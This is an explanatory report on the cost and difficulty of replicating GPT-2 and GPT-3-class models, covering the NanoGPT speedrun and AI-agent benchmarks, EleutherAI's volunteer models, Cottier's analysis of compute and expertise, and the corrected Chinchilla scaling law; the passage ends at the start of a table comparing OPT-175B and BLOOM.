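Willison (2024) reported that Karpathy's code could train the smallest GPT-2 in 90 minutes for $20. In Keller Jordan's NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, entrants race to train a model of the same size to a loss of 3.28 on a collection of web text, using eight H100s. The starting program took 45 minutes. By March 2026 METR counted 77 records, the latest at about 86 seconds. *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026) describes a record of 81.2 seconds in May, and Backlist's *@ypwang61* page (2026) lists one of 77.34 seconds in June, from the company Recursive. At nanochat's hourly rate, a run of that length costs about 50 cents, not counting the failed experiments behind each record.

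METR also classified the records by where their ideas came from. Techniques that entrants took directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adapted techniques another 3.0 times, and new inventions 1.6 times. Most of the gain was therefore available to anyone who could read the literature and make the techniques work. But *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* notes that many of the later improvements had appeared only in the contest's code.

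### Giving AI agents the written description

The speedrun also allows a more controlled test of how much a description conveys, because the programs before and after each record are available. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) turned 19 of these steps from one record to the next into tasks. An AI agent gets the old program and tries to reproduce the next speed-up. It gets either no hint or one or more of pseudocode (an outline of the new program's logic), a prose description and a miniature paper. An AI model drafted the hints, and the researchers checked and corrected them by hand.

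The score is the fraction of the speed-up recovered:

fraction recovered = (old time − agent's time) / (old time − new record's time).

If a record cut training from 10 minutes to 8 and the agent gets to 9, it has recovered half the time saved. Each agent had 20 attempts per task. The table shows the average percentage recovered over the 19 tasks, as a range across five ways of organizing the agent's search.

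| Hint | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudocode | 40–43 | 7–20 | 13–23 | 5–18 |
| Prose description | 16–26 | 6–10 | 9–19 | 3–14 |
| Miniature paper | 12–25 | 9–20 | 15–24 | 6–34 |
| All three | 24–46 | 24–41 | 14–26 | 10–31 |

Without hints, no agent averaged more than 20 percent. For o3-mini, an OpenAI model, pseudocode helped about twice as much as prose or a miniature paper. This fits the idea that a description helps more the closer it comes to code, but the pattern isn't clear for the other models. R1 mostly did worse with a single hint than with none, apparently because it attempted complicated changes and introduced bugs.

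Documentation for unfamiliar software didn't help either. One record relied on FlexAttention, a library that may not have been in the training data for R1 and o3-mini. When Zhao and colleagues added an explanation of the library with examples, o3-mini's recovery on that record fell from 10 percent to 6 percent, and R1's fell from 9 percent to 7 percent.

Errors also built up in one experiment where o3-mini had to continue from its own previous program instead of the human one. It recovered about 60 percent of the first speed-up, 20 percent of the second and none of the third. Someone copying a whole model from a paper is in a similar position, since each stage builds on their own earlier work.

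Scores on the benchmark depend on the model's ability to use the text as well as on the text itself. The benchmark has no comparison with human engineers working from the same hints, and the models of early 2025 were weak at using text by today's standard. Most of the newest tests give agents no hints. In May 2026, *AI Benchmark Digest* (Doroshenko, 2026) listed a best result of 9.3 percent on NanoGPT-Bench, in which agents try to repeat five months of human progress on the speedrun with a fixed amount of computing. According to a summary of the study, *NanoGPT-Bench*, the agents used most of that computing to adjust settings and seldom tried a new algorithm.

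Agents with more computing power did better on a narrower version of the contest. This version allows changes mainly to the optimizer and its settings, and counts training steps instead of time. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two agents that made about 10,000 runs in two weeks. The better one needed 2,930 steps, compared with a human best of 2,990.

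Human entrants had cut the record to 2,600 steps by August, when the company tested 18 newer models without hints or internet access. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports that the best, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, cut the count from 3,290 steps to 2,726 in just under nine days. That closed 82 percent of the gap to the human record, including about 41 percent in the first day. None of the models found a fundamentally new method. The techniques that worked resembled published ones, so the models may have seen written descriptions of them in training.

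Newer models can also make good use of a description. *D2K-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can turn experts' designs into efficient GPU kernels, the low-level programs that do a chip's arithmetic. At each of three speed thresholds, a larger share of the agents' kernels were both correct and fast enough when the agents had guidance.

Almost every model in the August experiment found the same winning ideas, and Prime Intellect attributed the gap between the models to how they ran their experiments. The stronger models repeated borderline tests with different random starting points and went back to rejected ideas after the rest of the program had changed. Weaker models gave up on an idea after one bad run, or blamed the idea for a crash they had caused themselves. Grok 4.5 twice dropped a useful technique because of bugs in its own code.

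## GPT-Neo, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX: volunteers with donated computing

In July 2020, two months after OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper, Connor Leahy and a few other enthusiasts started a chat server that became EleutherAI, a collective of volunteers. Leahy's earlier copy of GPT-2 had turned out far worse than the original. *EleutherAI* (2022), a paper on the group's way of working, says the initial goal was a replication of GPT-3 that anyone could use. CoreWeave, a cloud company that sponsored the work, names Sid Black and Leo Gao as the other two founders.

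GPT-J-6B, released about a year after the GPT-3 paper, performed almost as well as a GPT-3 model of similar size. The group's largest model, GPT-NeoX-20B, has about a ninth as many parameters as the full GPT-3 and did not match its performance.

| | GPT-Neo | GPT-J-6B | GPT-NeoX-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights released | March 2021 | June 2021 | February 2022 |
| Time since GPT-3's paper | 10 months | About 12 months | 20 months |
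| Parameters | 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion | 6 billion | 20 billion |
| Training tokens | About 395 billion (assumed) | About 395 billion (assumed) | About 472 billion |
| Chips | Google TPUs | Google TPUs | 96 Nvidia A100s |
| Who paid for them | Google | Google | CoreWeave |
| Training computation, in FLOP | 6.4 × 10^21 (larger model) | 1.4 × 10^22 | 5.7 × 10^22 |
| Share of GPT-3's computation | 2 percent | 4.5 percent | 18 percent |

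The computation figures use the 6ND rule. For GPT-Neo and GPT-J, they assume one full pass through the Pile, EleutherAI's own dataset. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) gives the dataset's size and the number of tokens per byte, which together make about 395 billion tokens. EleutherAI later put a pass at roughly 300 billion, which would lower both shares by a quarter. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) reports that the model trained for 150,000 steps of 3.15 million tokens each. Based on measured speed and running time, the chips did about 7.4 × 10^22 FLOP. The excess over the 6ND estimate is probably because the software discarded intermediate results to save memory and then recalculated them.

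### The Pile as a substitute for GPT-3's training text

OpenAI had not released or fully described GPT-3's training text, so EleutherAI's volunteers spent months assembling their own. They published the resulting dataset, the Pile, on 1 January 2021. It holds 825 gibibytes (about 886 gigabytes) of mostly English text from 22 sources.

Parts of the Pile substitute for particular parts of GPT-3's data. For web pages, Gao and colleagues extracted text from Common Crawl themselves and built OpenWebText2, an extension of the dataset behind OpenGPT-2. In place of the two book collections that OpenAI had not identified, they used Project Gutenberg, Books3 (which came from a private file-sharing site) and a set of books by unpublished authors. They also followed OpenAI in repeating the better sources, so one pass through the Pile includes Wikipedia three times.

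Books make up 15 percent of the Pile by weight, close to the 16 percent in GPT-3's mix. Web pages and Wikipedia supplied nearly all of GPT-3's remaining text but only 30 percent of the Pile. More than half of the Pile comes from more specialized collections, including biomedical papers, computer code, American court opinions, patents and mathematics exercises. Gao and colleagues wanted this variety because earlier work suggested that diverse text makes a model more generally capable. They also hoped the exercises would help with mathematics, where GPT-3 was weak. In their tests, models of GPT-2's size did better on benchmarks outside the Pile after training on the Pile than after training on Common Crawl text.

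The Pile therefore served as a substitute for GPT-3's missing training data, not a reconstruction of it. Black and colleagues call the training data almost certainly the biggest "known unknown" in comparisons between their model and GPT-3. Other developers could also use the Pile, and AI21 Labs told Black and colleagues that it had trained Jurassic-1 on the dataset.

A new tokenizer or a new dataset also makes losses hard to compare, because a model that predicts longer tokens has a harder task at each step. Gao and colleagues therefore measured bits per byte:

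bits per byte = (tokens ÷ bytes) × loss ÷ ln 2.

With GPT-2's tokenizer, the Pile has 0.29335 tokens per byte, so a loss of 2 nats per token is about 0.85 bits per byte. A model with another tokenizer can have a different loss per token but the same number of bits per byte.

### Free chips

Leahy still had access to Google's TPUs from his GPT-2 project, and the group used them for GPT-Neo. They had to work with TensorFlow, which had already taken up many hours of his time in 2019, and with a more obscure library built on it for very large models. In a history of its first year, EleutherAI (2021) calls TensorFlow's documentation a "kafkaesque nightmare". Members could try early versions of the GPT-Neo models in one channel on the server, "mostly to laugh at how terrible they were". The group regarded the two models as practice and left them in storage for months before releasing them.

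For GPT-J, Ben Wang and others used JAX, a newer Google library, to write simpler software that gave them far less trouble. They trained the model on spare TPUs while the group waited for other chips.

The TPUs were not enough for a full copy of GPT-3. On 2 January 2021, EleutherAI announced that CoreWeave would provide the GPUs for a model of that size. Neither side paid the other, but EleutherAI promised to thank the company prominently, publish the weights and distil the model into a version cheaper to run. Cottier found that CoreWeave was just starting its cloud business and wanted to test its hardware. CoreWeave could also offer GPT-NeoX-20B through its own service for a week before anyone could download the weights.

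By July 2021, EleutherAI reported that its code could handle 175 billion parameters and that it was waiting only for hardware. A global GPU shortage had delayed its computing cluster.

### Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed

EleutherAI had built its training code on two free programs, Nvidia's Megatron-LM and Microsoft's DeepSpeed, which split the training of one model across many chips. The weights of GPT-NeoX-20B take up 40 gigabytes at two bytes each, enough to fill the memory of one of the group's A100 chips, and the optimizer has to store several more numbers for every weight. The group had twelve servers with eight A100s each and divided the work among them in three ways.

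Tensor parallelism splits the large tables of numbers inside each layer. Two chips each held half of a layer's tables, did half of the multiplication and combined their results before going on. This method needs very fast connections because the chips must exchange data within every layer.

Pipeline parallelism gives different layers to different chips. The group divided the model's 44 layers into four consecutive blocks and gave each block to a pair of chips, which passed its output to the next pair. The software fed the batch through in small portions so that all four pairs could work at once. One copy of the model used eight chips, which filled one server.

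Data parallelism trains several copies of the model on different text. Each of the twelve servers processed 32 sets of four passages, then the servers averaged their adjustments to the weights, which kept the copies identical. Only this exchange had to cross the slower network between servers. DeepSpeed also saved memory by dividing the optimizer's stored numbers among the servers.

With this arrangement, each chip ran at 117 trillion FLOP per second, about 38 percent of its theoretical peak. The Allen Institute's professional team reported a similar 41 percent in 2025, although on different chips.

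Cottier found that the developers of OPT-175B, Jurassic-1-Jumbo and BLOOM, an open model from the BigScience collaboration, had all used Megatron-LM. All except Meta, which made OPT-175B, had apparently also used DeepSpeed. The code therefore helped well-funded companies as well as volunteers. Sid Black, who did most of the work on GPT-NeoX-20B, told Cottier that both programs were frustrating and time-consuming to use and extend, but he found Megatron-LM "really fast" and was glad to have them.

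EleutherAI's experience with GPT-NeoX-20B suggests that training a large language model with Nvidia's Megatron code is harder than some researchers have claimed. Aaron Gokaslan, who had finished OpenGPT-2 just before Nvidia released the code, told the researcher Toby Shevlane that with it and enough money, a high-school student could train a model like GPT-2. Cottier thought that after Nvidia extended the code in 2021, the same was true of GPT-3.

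### Training GPT-NeoX-20B

EleutherAI's first attempts to use CoreWeave's cluster, in the second half of 2021, went poorly. In a history of its second year, the group reports two weeks of trial and error with the network between the servers, a type that no member had used. The members then started the run without enough disk space for all the checkpoints they wanted to keep. They had to move files by hand, forgot more than once, and had to repair the damage after the run crashed.

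Black and colleagues also found a programming mistake too late to restart training. Two parts of each layer should have shared a normalization step, which keeps the numbers in a stable range, but the code gave each part its own. The mistake had no effect on performance in small experiments afterwards.

The group could not try many settings at full size, so it relied on the GPT-3 paper. It used the batch size of the full GPT-3 and a learning rate between the ones OpenAI had published for its models of 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. The main text of the group's own paper misstates that rate as 0.97 × 10^-5. The configuration in the appendix has 9.7 × 10^-5, which is ten times as high and does lie between OpenAI's two rates. Anyone who replicated the model from the main text alone would therefore have used the wrong learning rate.

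The group departed from GPT-3's design in other respects. It represented word order differently, calculated two parts of each layer at the same time for speed, and left out GPT-3's sparse attention layers because they were harder to program. Black and colleagues admit that after so many changes, the borrowed settings were almost certainly no longer the best.

Stella Biderman, the project's lead scientist, told Cottier that by then the group had trained several models of 1 to 4 billion parameters as well as GPT-J, and largely knew what they were doing. They had also spent a lot of time talking to researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, much as the British laser builders in Collins's study had telephoned laboratories with a working laser. Even so, she thought they had probably been a bit lucky, because they had been able to do so little testing. The final run took 1,830 hours, and all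 the tests and evaluations together took about half as long.

The group planned to stop after one pass through the Pile, at the end of 2021. But the loss was still falling, so they began a second pass and stopped in late January 2022.

### Scores against GPT-3

OpenAI sold access to four sizes of GPT-3 without officially confirming how large they were. In the Pile paper, Gao and colleagues assumed that the second-largest, Curie, had 13 billion parameters. Black and colleagues put it at 6.7 billion, which makes it the closest match for GPT-J. GPT-NeoX-20B is between Curie and DaVinci, the full GPT-3, in size. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly with no worked examples in the prompt.

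| Test | GPT-J-6B | Curie | GPT-NeoX-20B | DaVinci |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 68.3 | 69.3 | 72.0 | 75.2 |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuation) | 51.8 | 50.5 | 53.5 | 59.2 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 17.0 | 19.6 | 25.9 | 40.9 |
| Average of 16 language tests | 45.0 | 46.8 | 48.1 | 51.9 |
| Two-digit addition | 23.8 | 2.5 | 57.0 | 76.9 |
| Two-digit subtraction | 21.6 | 7.6 | 68.0 | 58.0 |

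GPT-J scored 1.7 points below Curie on average, mostly because of one small test with a standard error of about 5 points. Without that test, the difference is 0.6 points. By this measure, volunteers matched a GPT-3 model of about 6.7 billion parameters roughly a year after the paper. GPT-NeoX-20B beat Curie but scored 3.7 points, or about 7 percent, below DaVinci, well outside the 2 percent that Cottier allowed for a replication. The gap was widest on factual questions.

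Both EleutherAI models were far better than Curie at arithmetic, and GPT-NeoX-20B also beat DaVinci at subtraction. Black and colleagues suspect that the equations in the Pile explain this. They cite research showing that GPT-J does better on calculations that appear more often in the Pile, so the advantage may not extend to unfamiliar problems. A copy trained on substitute data can have a similar average score to the original but different strengths.

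Scores also depend on how a group runs the tests. When EleutherAI (2022) announced GPT-NeoX-20B, its average on language tests was lower than that of a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta because of a bug in the code that joined the model's separately stored pieces. In the later paper, which avoided the bug, GPT-NeoX-20B beat Meta's model on 22 of 32 evaluations and lost on four. EleutherAI also found that on one multiple-choice exam, scoring the text of each answer instead of its letter raised results about as much as going from 6.7 billion to 175 billion parameters. The group also could not afford to run GPT-3 on the versions of the language tests that give a model five worked examples, where EleutherAI's own models improved most.

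### Why the project stopped at 20 billion parameters

Cottier's explanation is that EleutherAI could not get enough chips because of the shortage and CoreWeave's budget. He considered expertise the second-largest obstacle for groups trying to build models like GPT-3. An EleutherAI member replied that the group had chosen not to speed up the race to build more powerful models and had other priorities.

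For the period up to February 2022, the evidence favours Cottier. In mid-2021 the group was still publicly looking for enough GPUs to train a model of GPT-3's size. The 96-GPU cluster it eventually got was too small, since matching GPT-3's training computation would have taken about 14 months at the pace of the GPT-NeoX-20B run.

Whether the team had the skill is harder to judge. Black estimated a 40 to 50 percent chance that it had the necessary talent and lacked only computing power. Cottier thought this was probably too high, since a larger run would have brought unforeseen problems. He still gave the team a more than 20 percent chance of succeeding by February 2022 if it had had enough chips from the start.

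A lack of chips is a weaker explanation for what happened afterwards. Cottier estimated that, under DeepMind's scaling laws of March 2022, a model with 15 billion parameters could match GPT-3 if it trained on about 1.2 trillion tokens. The group didn't try to train such a model, though it would have taken less than twice the computation of GPT-NeoX-20B, or about five months on the same cluster. The group would also have needed more text or several passes through the Pile.

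By then many of the people who could have done it were leaving. Leahy launched a company, Conjecture, in March 2022 to work on AI safety, partly because he wanted an organization that would keep dangerous information private. Wang and Gao joined OpenAI. EleutherAI describes a long lull and says it was hard to keep volunteers who were learning skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. Other groups were also releasing large models, and by the end of 2022 the largest public one was as big as GPT-3. EleutherAI had wanted such models mainly for research, and it no longer had to train them itself. Its website gives the availability of other groups' models as the reason for its later shift towards studying how models work.

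There is less evidence that worry about a race was the deciding reason. Leahy's move and his 2019 decision to withhold his GPT-2 weights both fit that explanation. But Black and colleagues defended the release of GPT-NeoX-20B by arguing that the most aggressive developers already had stronger models, and that the most important thing they had learned from GPT-3 was that scaling up works. By 2022 the same argument would have applied to a full copy of GPT-3.

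## Why GPT-3 took one to two years to match

EleutherAI's volunteers lacked the chips to copy GPT-3, but many companies had them or could buy them, and most still took at least a year to train a comparable model. Ben Cottier's study for Rethink Priorities, a think tank, is the most detailed attempt to explain the delay. Cottier spent about 500 hours on it, mostly between April and August 2022. He wrote nine case studies, using public sources and consulting about 30 people, roughly 17 of whom had worked on large language models. He also surveyed all the models he could find up to September 2022 and counted 13 in GPT-3's class, including GPT-3.

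Cottier had medium to high confidence in his account of what happened and why, and less in his predictions. Many of his figures are estimates whose ranges span a factor of ten. In the study's spreadsheet, he warns that the data is incomplete and that the sources are not always the most reliable.

### The first models of GPT-3's class

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training finished (mostly estimates) | Cottier's comparison with GPT-3 |
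|---|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-α | Huawei, with Chinese universities and state laboratories | 207 billion | October 2020 | Worse |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | December 2020 | Better |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver | 204 billion | May 2021 | Plausibly as good |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs | 178 billion | June 2021 | Similar |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 billion | July 2021 | Better |
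| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur | 245 billion | July 2021 | Probably similar |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu | 260 billion | September 2021 | Probably similar |
| PaLM | Google | 540 billion | November 2021 | Much better |

PanGu-α is in the table because of its size, but it was trained with too little computation to count as GPT-3 class. Some of the other classifications are uncertain. One database lists HyperCLOVA's training at 5.4 × 10^22 FLOP, while the 6ND rule and Naver's figures give 6.9 × 10^23, more than twelve times as much. Cottier gave even odds that HyperCLOVA was at least as good as GPT-3. Four of the eight models work mainly in Chinese or Korean, so they have few tests in common with GPT-3.

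All these developers were companies that did machine-learning research and had more than $10 million in capital, or partnerships that included such a company. Cottier was 85 percent confident that this was true of every publicly known model of this class in the two years after GPT-3. AI21 Labs, the smallest, had raised about $34.5 million before it announced Jurassic-1, so a training run costing a few million dollars was a large risk. Naver had assets of about $13 billion. The Chinese government supported PanGu-α and ERNIE through Peng Cheng Laboratory, and French agencies later paid for BLOOM's computing, but Cottier found no government laboratory that had built such a model alone.

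### What GPT-3 and its copy cost

Meta's OPT-175B was the only deliberate copy of GPT-3 at full size, so Cottier used it to estimate what a replication takes. The brackets give 90 percent ranges.

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All computing, including experiments and failed runs | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
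| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Project start to trained model | 92 days | 78 days |

Faster chips and more efficient use of them explain much of the sevenfold fall in the cost of the final run. OpenAI used Nvidia's V100, with a peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP per second. Meta used the A100, which reaches 312 trillion and cost about the same to rent in 2022. Meta also reported reaching 47 percent of peak speed, compared with 21 percent for GPT-3. Together, the two improvements gave Meta about 5.6 times as much computation per dollar.

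Cottier estimated that an average project in this class spent 16 times as much on computing as on labour, with a 90 percent range of 3 to 81. He put the labour cost at $1.7 million, counting salaries but not benefits or recruiting. He also put computing at 87 percent of the two costs combined, a ratio of about 7 to 1. The two estimates probably differ because a few projects with very high ratios raise the average.

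A later paper by Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), gives a much lower ratio. It covers the whole development of GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Staff pay, including company shares, made up 29 to 49 percent of the cost, so chips and energy cost between 1 and 2.5 times as much as staff. Without the shares, the ratio was still at most about 4 to 1.

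The two studies also differ on the cost of the chips. Cottier and colleagues put the hardware cost of GPT-3's whole development at $4 million, a twelfth of the earlier estimate for computing. They counted only the chips' loss of value during use, which on average gives about half the figure based on rental prices. They also assumed that total computing was 1.2 to 4 times that of the final training run, whereas Cottier's earlier study assumed 2 to 5 times. These changes explain only part of the difference, so the dollar figures from 2022 for GPT-3 are best treated as rough upper estimates.

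Cottier pointed out that a project can stall because it can't find a few experienced engineers, even if their salaries are a small part of its budget.

### How skill can replace money

Cottier wrote a simple formula for how far skill can make up for a small budget:

B = K × Q × P × D ÷ U.

B is the computing budget and Q is the computation in the final run. P is the on-demand rental price of a FLOP on a chip running at its peak speed. K is the overhead for experiments, so if K is 3, the whole project uses three times the computation of the final run. U is utilization. D is the hardware discount, the fraction of the on-demand price that the group pays. D was 0.63 with Google's discount for a one-year commitment, and Cottier assumed 0.3 for a group with its own chips.

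Training GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP (Q). Renting an A100 cost $2.93 an hour, or about $0.0026 for every 10^15 FLOP at peak speed. A perfect run at the full rental price would have cost about $820,000, and a real project costs that amount times K × D ÷ U.

| Budget | K | U | D | Resulting cost | Who could manage it, in Cottier's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | $0.98 million | Only the top laboratories |
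| $3 million | 4 | 0.4 | 0.35 | $2.9 million | A start-up with $10 million in capital and four engineers with a year's experience each |
| $10 million | 5 | 0.3 | 0.63 | $8.6 million | Four people with two years' experience between them |

A group with $1 million has to know almost exactly how to train the model before it starts, while a group with $10 million can waste most of its computing as it learns. In his conclusions, Cottier raised the $1 million figure to about $2 million, with a range of $0.5 million to $5 million, and was 70 percent confident that the overall picture was right.

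Only part of the saving comes from skill. The $10 million case costs nearly nine times as much as the $1 million case. Owning chips instead of renting them accounts for a factor of 2.1, and fewer experiments and better utilization account for the remaining factor of about 4.

EleutherAI's results don't fit the formula's link between skill and status very well. The volunteers who trained GPT-NeoX-20B reached 38 percent utilization, compared with OpenAI's 21 percent for GPT-3, and their tests added only 50 percent more computation, so K was 1.5. At those figures, the formula gives a cost of about $2 million for a full copy of GPT-3 on chips rented for a year, but a run almost six times as long on a much larger model would probably have brought more failures. The volunteers also had Nvidia's free training code and newer chips than OpenAI, both of which anyone else could get.

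### Whether groups lacked money or skill

Cottier ranked access to computing as the main obstacle and expertise as the second. The groups that succeeded each had roughly $1 million to $10 million to spend on chips. By comparison, he estimated that gathering GPT-3's raw text would cost about $660,000. A shortage of computing may explain why PanGu-α's developers trained it on only about 40 billion tokens, against 300 billion for GPT-3. Cottier thought it about as likely that they ran out of time or hit a technical problem they couldn't fix.

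A researcher at an AI safety laboratory told Cottier that a group needed enough computing power to train the model several times, because the first attempt would probably fail. It also needed specialists in training across many machines. The researcher thought universities mainly struggled to hire engineers to write the software, since the work is far from what doctoral students learn or get credit for. On the teams Cottier studied, about 40 percent of members worked on this kind of infrastructure.

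The published details seem to have saved less time than one might expect. Cottier guessed that a complete list of training settings saves a copier about 8 percent of the total computing cost, and that using GPT-3's settings shortened EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B project by a month. He thought the lack of ready-made training code delayed that project by two months and Meta's by two weeks, and that the lack of a public dataset delayed EleutherAI by another four weeks. These central guesses are small compared with the one to two years that most groups took, but the ranges are wide, and his high estimate for EleutherAI's delay from the lack of training code alone is six months.

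A shortage of money or skill can explain why no university or volunteer group matched GPT-3 in that time, but it is a poor explanation for the delay at Google, which invented the transformer, or at Meta. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay on GPT-3, calls the scale of such models trivial by global standards. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, told Cottier that Google clearly had the resources to build an equivalent even before OpenAI did, but that doing so may not have been a priority.

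Meta's schedule also suggests that the delay was mostly due to a late start. By Cottier's estimates, Meta finished training OPT-175B in January 2022, 78 days after the project began, and published it four months later. So about 17 of the 23 months between the GPT-3 and OPT papers had passed before Meta started.

### Interest and publicity

Before GPT-3, many researchers doubted that a much larger model would be worth the money. *The Scaling Hypothesis* acknowledges that its author, like most people, was surprised that increasing model size kept bringing benefits.

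DeepMind paid attention to scale earlier than most. Geoffrey Irving told Cottier that soon after he arrived from OpenAI in late 2019, DeepMind had begun building larger language models for AI safety research, and that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Google had at least as much computing power and engineering talent as DeepMind but finished PaLM about 11 months after DeepMind finished Gopher. Cottier attributed the difference mainly to Google's weaker interest in scaling language models.

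Cottier also estimated how much earlier than expected GPT-3 came. The average trend in computation for language models pointed to a model of its scale in about June 2022, 25 months after GPT-3. The most ambitious models often used ten times the computation of the trend, which would have moved the date up to July 2020, only two months after GPT-3. The researcher at the safety laboratory thought GPT-3 had pushed others in this direction about a year early. Cottier gave these three estimates weights of 30, 50 and 20 percent and concluded that GPT-3 had come 11 months early, though the estimates differed widely.

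Cottier considered publicity the most important factor in speeding up later models, ahead of donated computing and free training software. OpenAI wrote the GPT-3 paper in a deliberately dull style and published it on 28 May 2020 without its usual blog post. Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1 or 2 percent of their peak until 11 July. They peaked in the week of 19 July, after people with early access to OpenAI's API, its paid service for programmers, showed the model writing working software. Toby Shevlane found a similar jump in the roughly 63,000 tweets about GPT-3 he collected from those weeks.

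The dates fit the explanation that publicity prompted these projects. Naver announced new supercomputers in October 2020 and its model in May 2021, and most of the other companies finished within a few months of Naver. A three-month project that started after the publicity would have had plenty of time to finish by then. But the paper could have prompted the projects instead, and the dates fit that almost as well, since the paper and the surge in interest were only about seven weeks apart. Cottier guessed that GPT-3 brought forward the work at DeepMind and Google by six months, with a range of 1 to 18, but could not tell whether they were responding to inside knowledge, the paper or the publicity.

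A lack of interest therefore seems the best explanation for the delay at the large companies, though it is hard to separate from price. Companies that waited until 2021 got faster chips and free software that could split a model of GPT-3's size across thousands of chips, so some may have sensibly waited for costs to fall.

### Delayed publication

OpenAI and DeepMind also delayed publishing their papers. Cottier guessed that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in October 2019, seven months before publishing the paper, and needed only three of those months for testing and writing. A senior member of OpenAI told Shevlane that the company had delayed the paper because of concerns about advanced AI, but also said that a few months "doesn't really count". They also described the pressure of waiting when a competitor might publish first.

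This delay gave others a later start, but it can't explain why they needed one to two years after the paper appeared. DeepMind's delay could have mattered more, because it kept Gopher secret until December 2021. An earlier paper would have shown others that a second laboratory had succeeded and given them its advice on training at that scale. Cottier thought both delays had probably slowed the spread of such models significantly, but he did not estimate by how much. At least five other groups finished models of this class before the Gopher paper appeared, so none of them needed it.

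### The Chinchilla scaling law

In March 2022 DeepMind published a way to reach GPT-3's performance with less computation. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues had trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, to find the best way to divide a fixed amount of computation between parameters and training tokens. They found that a model with twice as many parameters should train on twice as many tokens. They then trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on about 20 tokens per parameter, compared with fewer than two for GPT-3. Chinchilla used as much computation as Gopher and performed significantly better with a quarter of the parameters.

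Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best division in three ways. The third was to fit a formula for the loss L of a model with N parameters and D training tokens:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28.

The first term is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. The second is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by having a limited amount of training text. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the second term is about 0.06, the third is about 0.25, and the total loss is about 2.00. The formula therefore implies that GPT-3 was too large for the amount of text it was trained on.

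Cottier used the 6ND rule to estimate which model could match GPT-3's predicted loss with the least compute. It would have 15 billion parameters and train on 1.17 trillion tokens, using 1.05 × 10^23 FLOP, a third of GPT-3's total. The final training run would have cost about $290,000 on a group's own chips, or $960,000 at full rental prices. He noted that equal loss doesn't guarantee equal benchmark scores. As partial support for his estimate, he cited AlexaTM, a 20-billion-parameter model trained on a similar amount of text, which beat GPT-3 on two benchmarks.

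### The attempt to replicate the law

The formula that Cottier used had the wrong constants. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues tried to replicate this third method in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). DeepMind had not published the results of individual training runs, so Besiroglu's team recovered 240 of them from a chart in DeepMind's paper. Each dot's position gave the model's size and computation, and its colour gave the loss.

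Their best fit was

L = 1.82 + 482.0 ÷ N^0.348 + 2085.4 ÷ D^0.366.

Besiroglu and colleagues traced the discrepancy to two mistakes. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded the exponent for data from 0.2849 to 0.28, which raises the penalty for too little text by about 13 percent for a typical dataset. The more precise value appeared only in comments in the paper's source file. Their fitting program also stopped before reaching the best fit, because it averaged the errors instead of adding them. One of the lead authors confirmed this.

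The early stop also explained why some results were implausibly precise. Hoffmann and colleagues had reported a range of only 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that describes how model size should grow with computation. A range that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs, and they had probably done fewer than 500.

The correction changes Cottier's estimate considerably. The table repeats his calculation with the unrounded constants and with the new fit.

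| Constants | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Computation (FLOP) | Saving over GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published, rounded | 15 billion | 1.17 trillion | 78 | 1.05 × 10^23 | 3.0 times |
| Original, unrounded | 20 billion | 1.06 trillion | 52 | 1.3 × 10^23 | 2.4 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 41 billion | 0.78 trillion | 19 | 1.9 × 10^23 | 1.6 times |

The last row is the most credible, because it agrees with DeepMind's other two methods and with the 20 tokens per parameter DeepMind chose for Chinchilla. It still extrapolates from much smaller models, and its constants have large margins of error. By the new fit, to match GPT-3, a model with 15 billion parameters would need about 3.8 trillion tokens and slightly more computation than GPT-3 used.

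Two later papers support DeepMind's main advice to increase model size and training data equally. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested how much the results depend on details of the method and confirmed the advice. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) describes another recovery of the data from DeepMind's charts, which gave an exponent of about 0.50, consistent with equal growth, and a range more than forty times as wide as the published one.

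The smaller saving makes a chip shortage a better explanation for why EleutherAI decided not to try again after March 2022. With the corrected constants, the group's cluster would have needed more than eight months to train a model as good as GPT-3, rather than the five that Cottier's figures imply. The model would also have been twice the size of any the group had trained.

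## What the OPT-175B and BLOOM logbooks record

Meta's engineers trained OPT-175B, their copy of GPT-3, in under three months and kept a 114-page logbook. In March 2022 BigScience, a collaboration of more than 1,000 researchers, began training BLOOM, a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters, and let anyone follow the training statistics live. Both teams then published their notes, which are some of the best evidence of the practical knowledge that engineers need and papers leave out. Meta AI said it released its logbook so that others could build on the work and see how much computing and human effort it had taken.

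| | OPT-175B | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|
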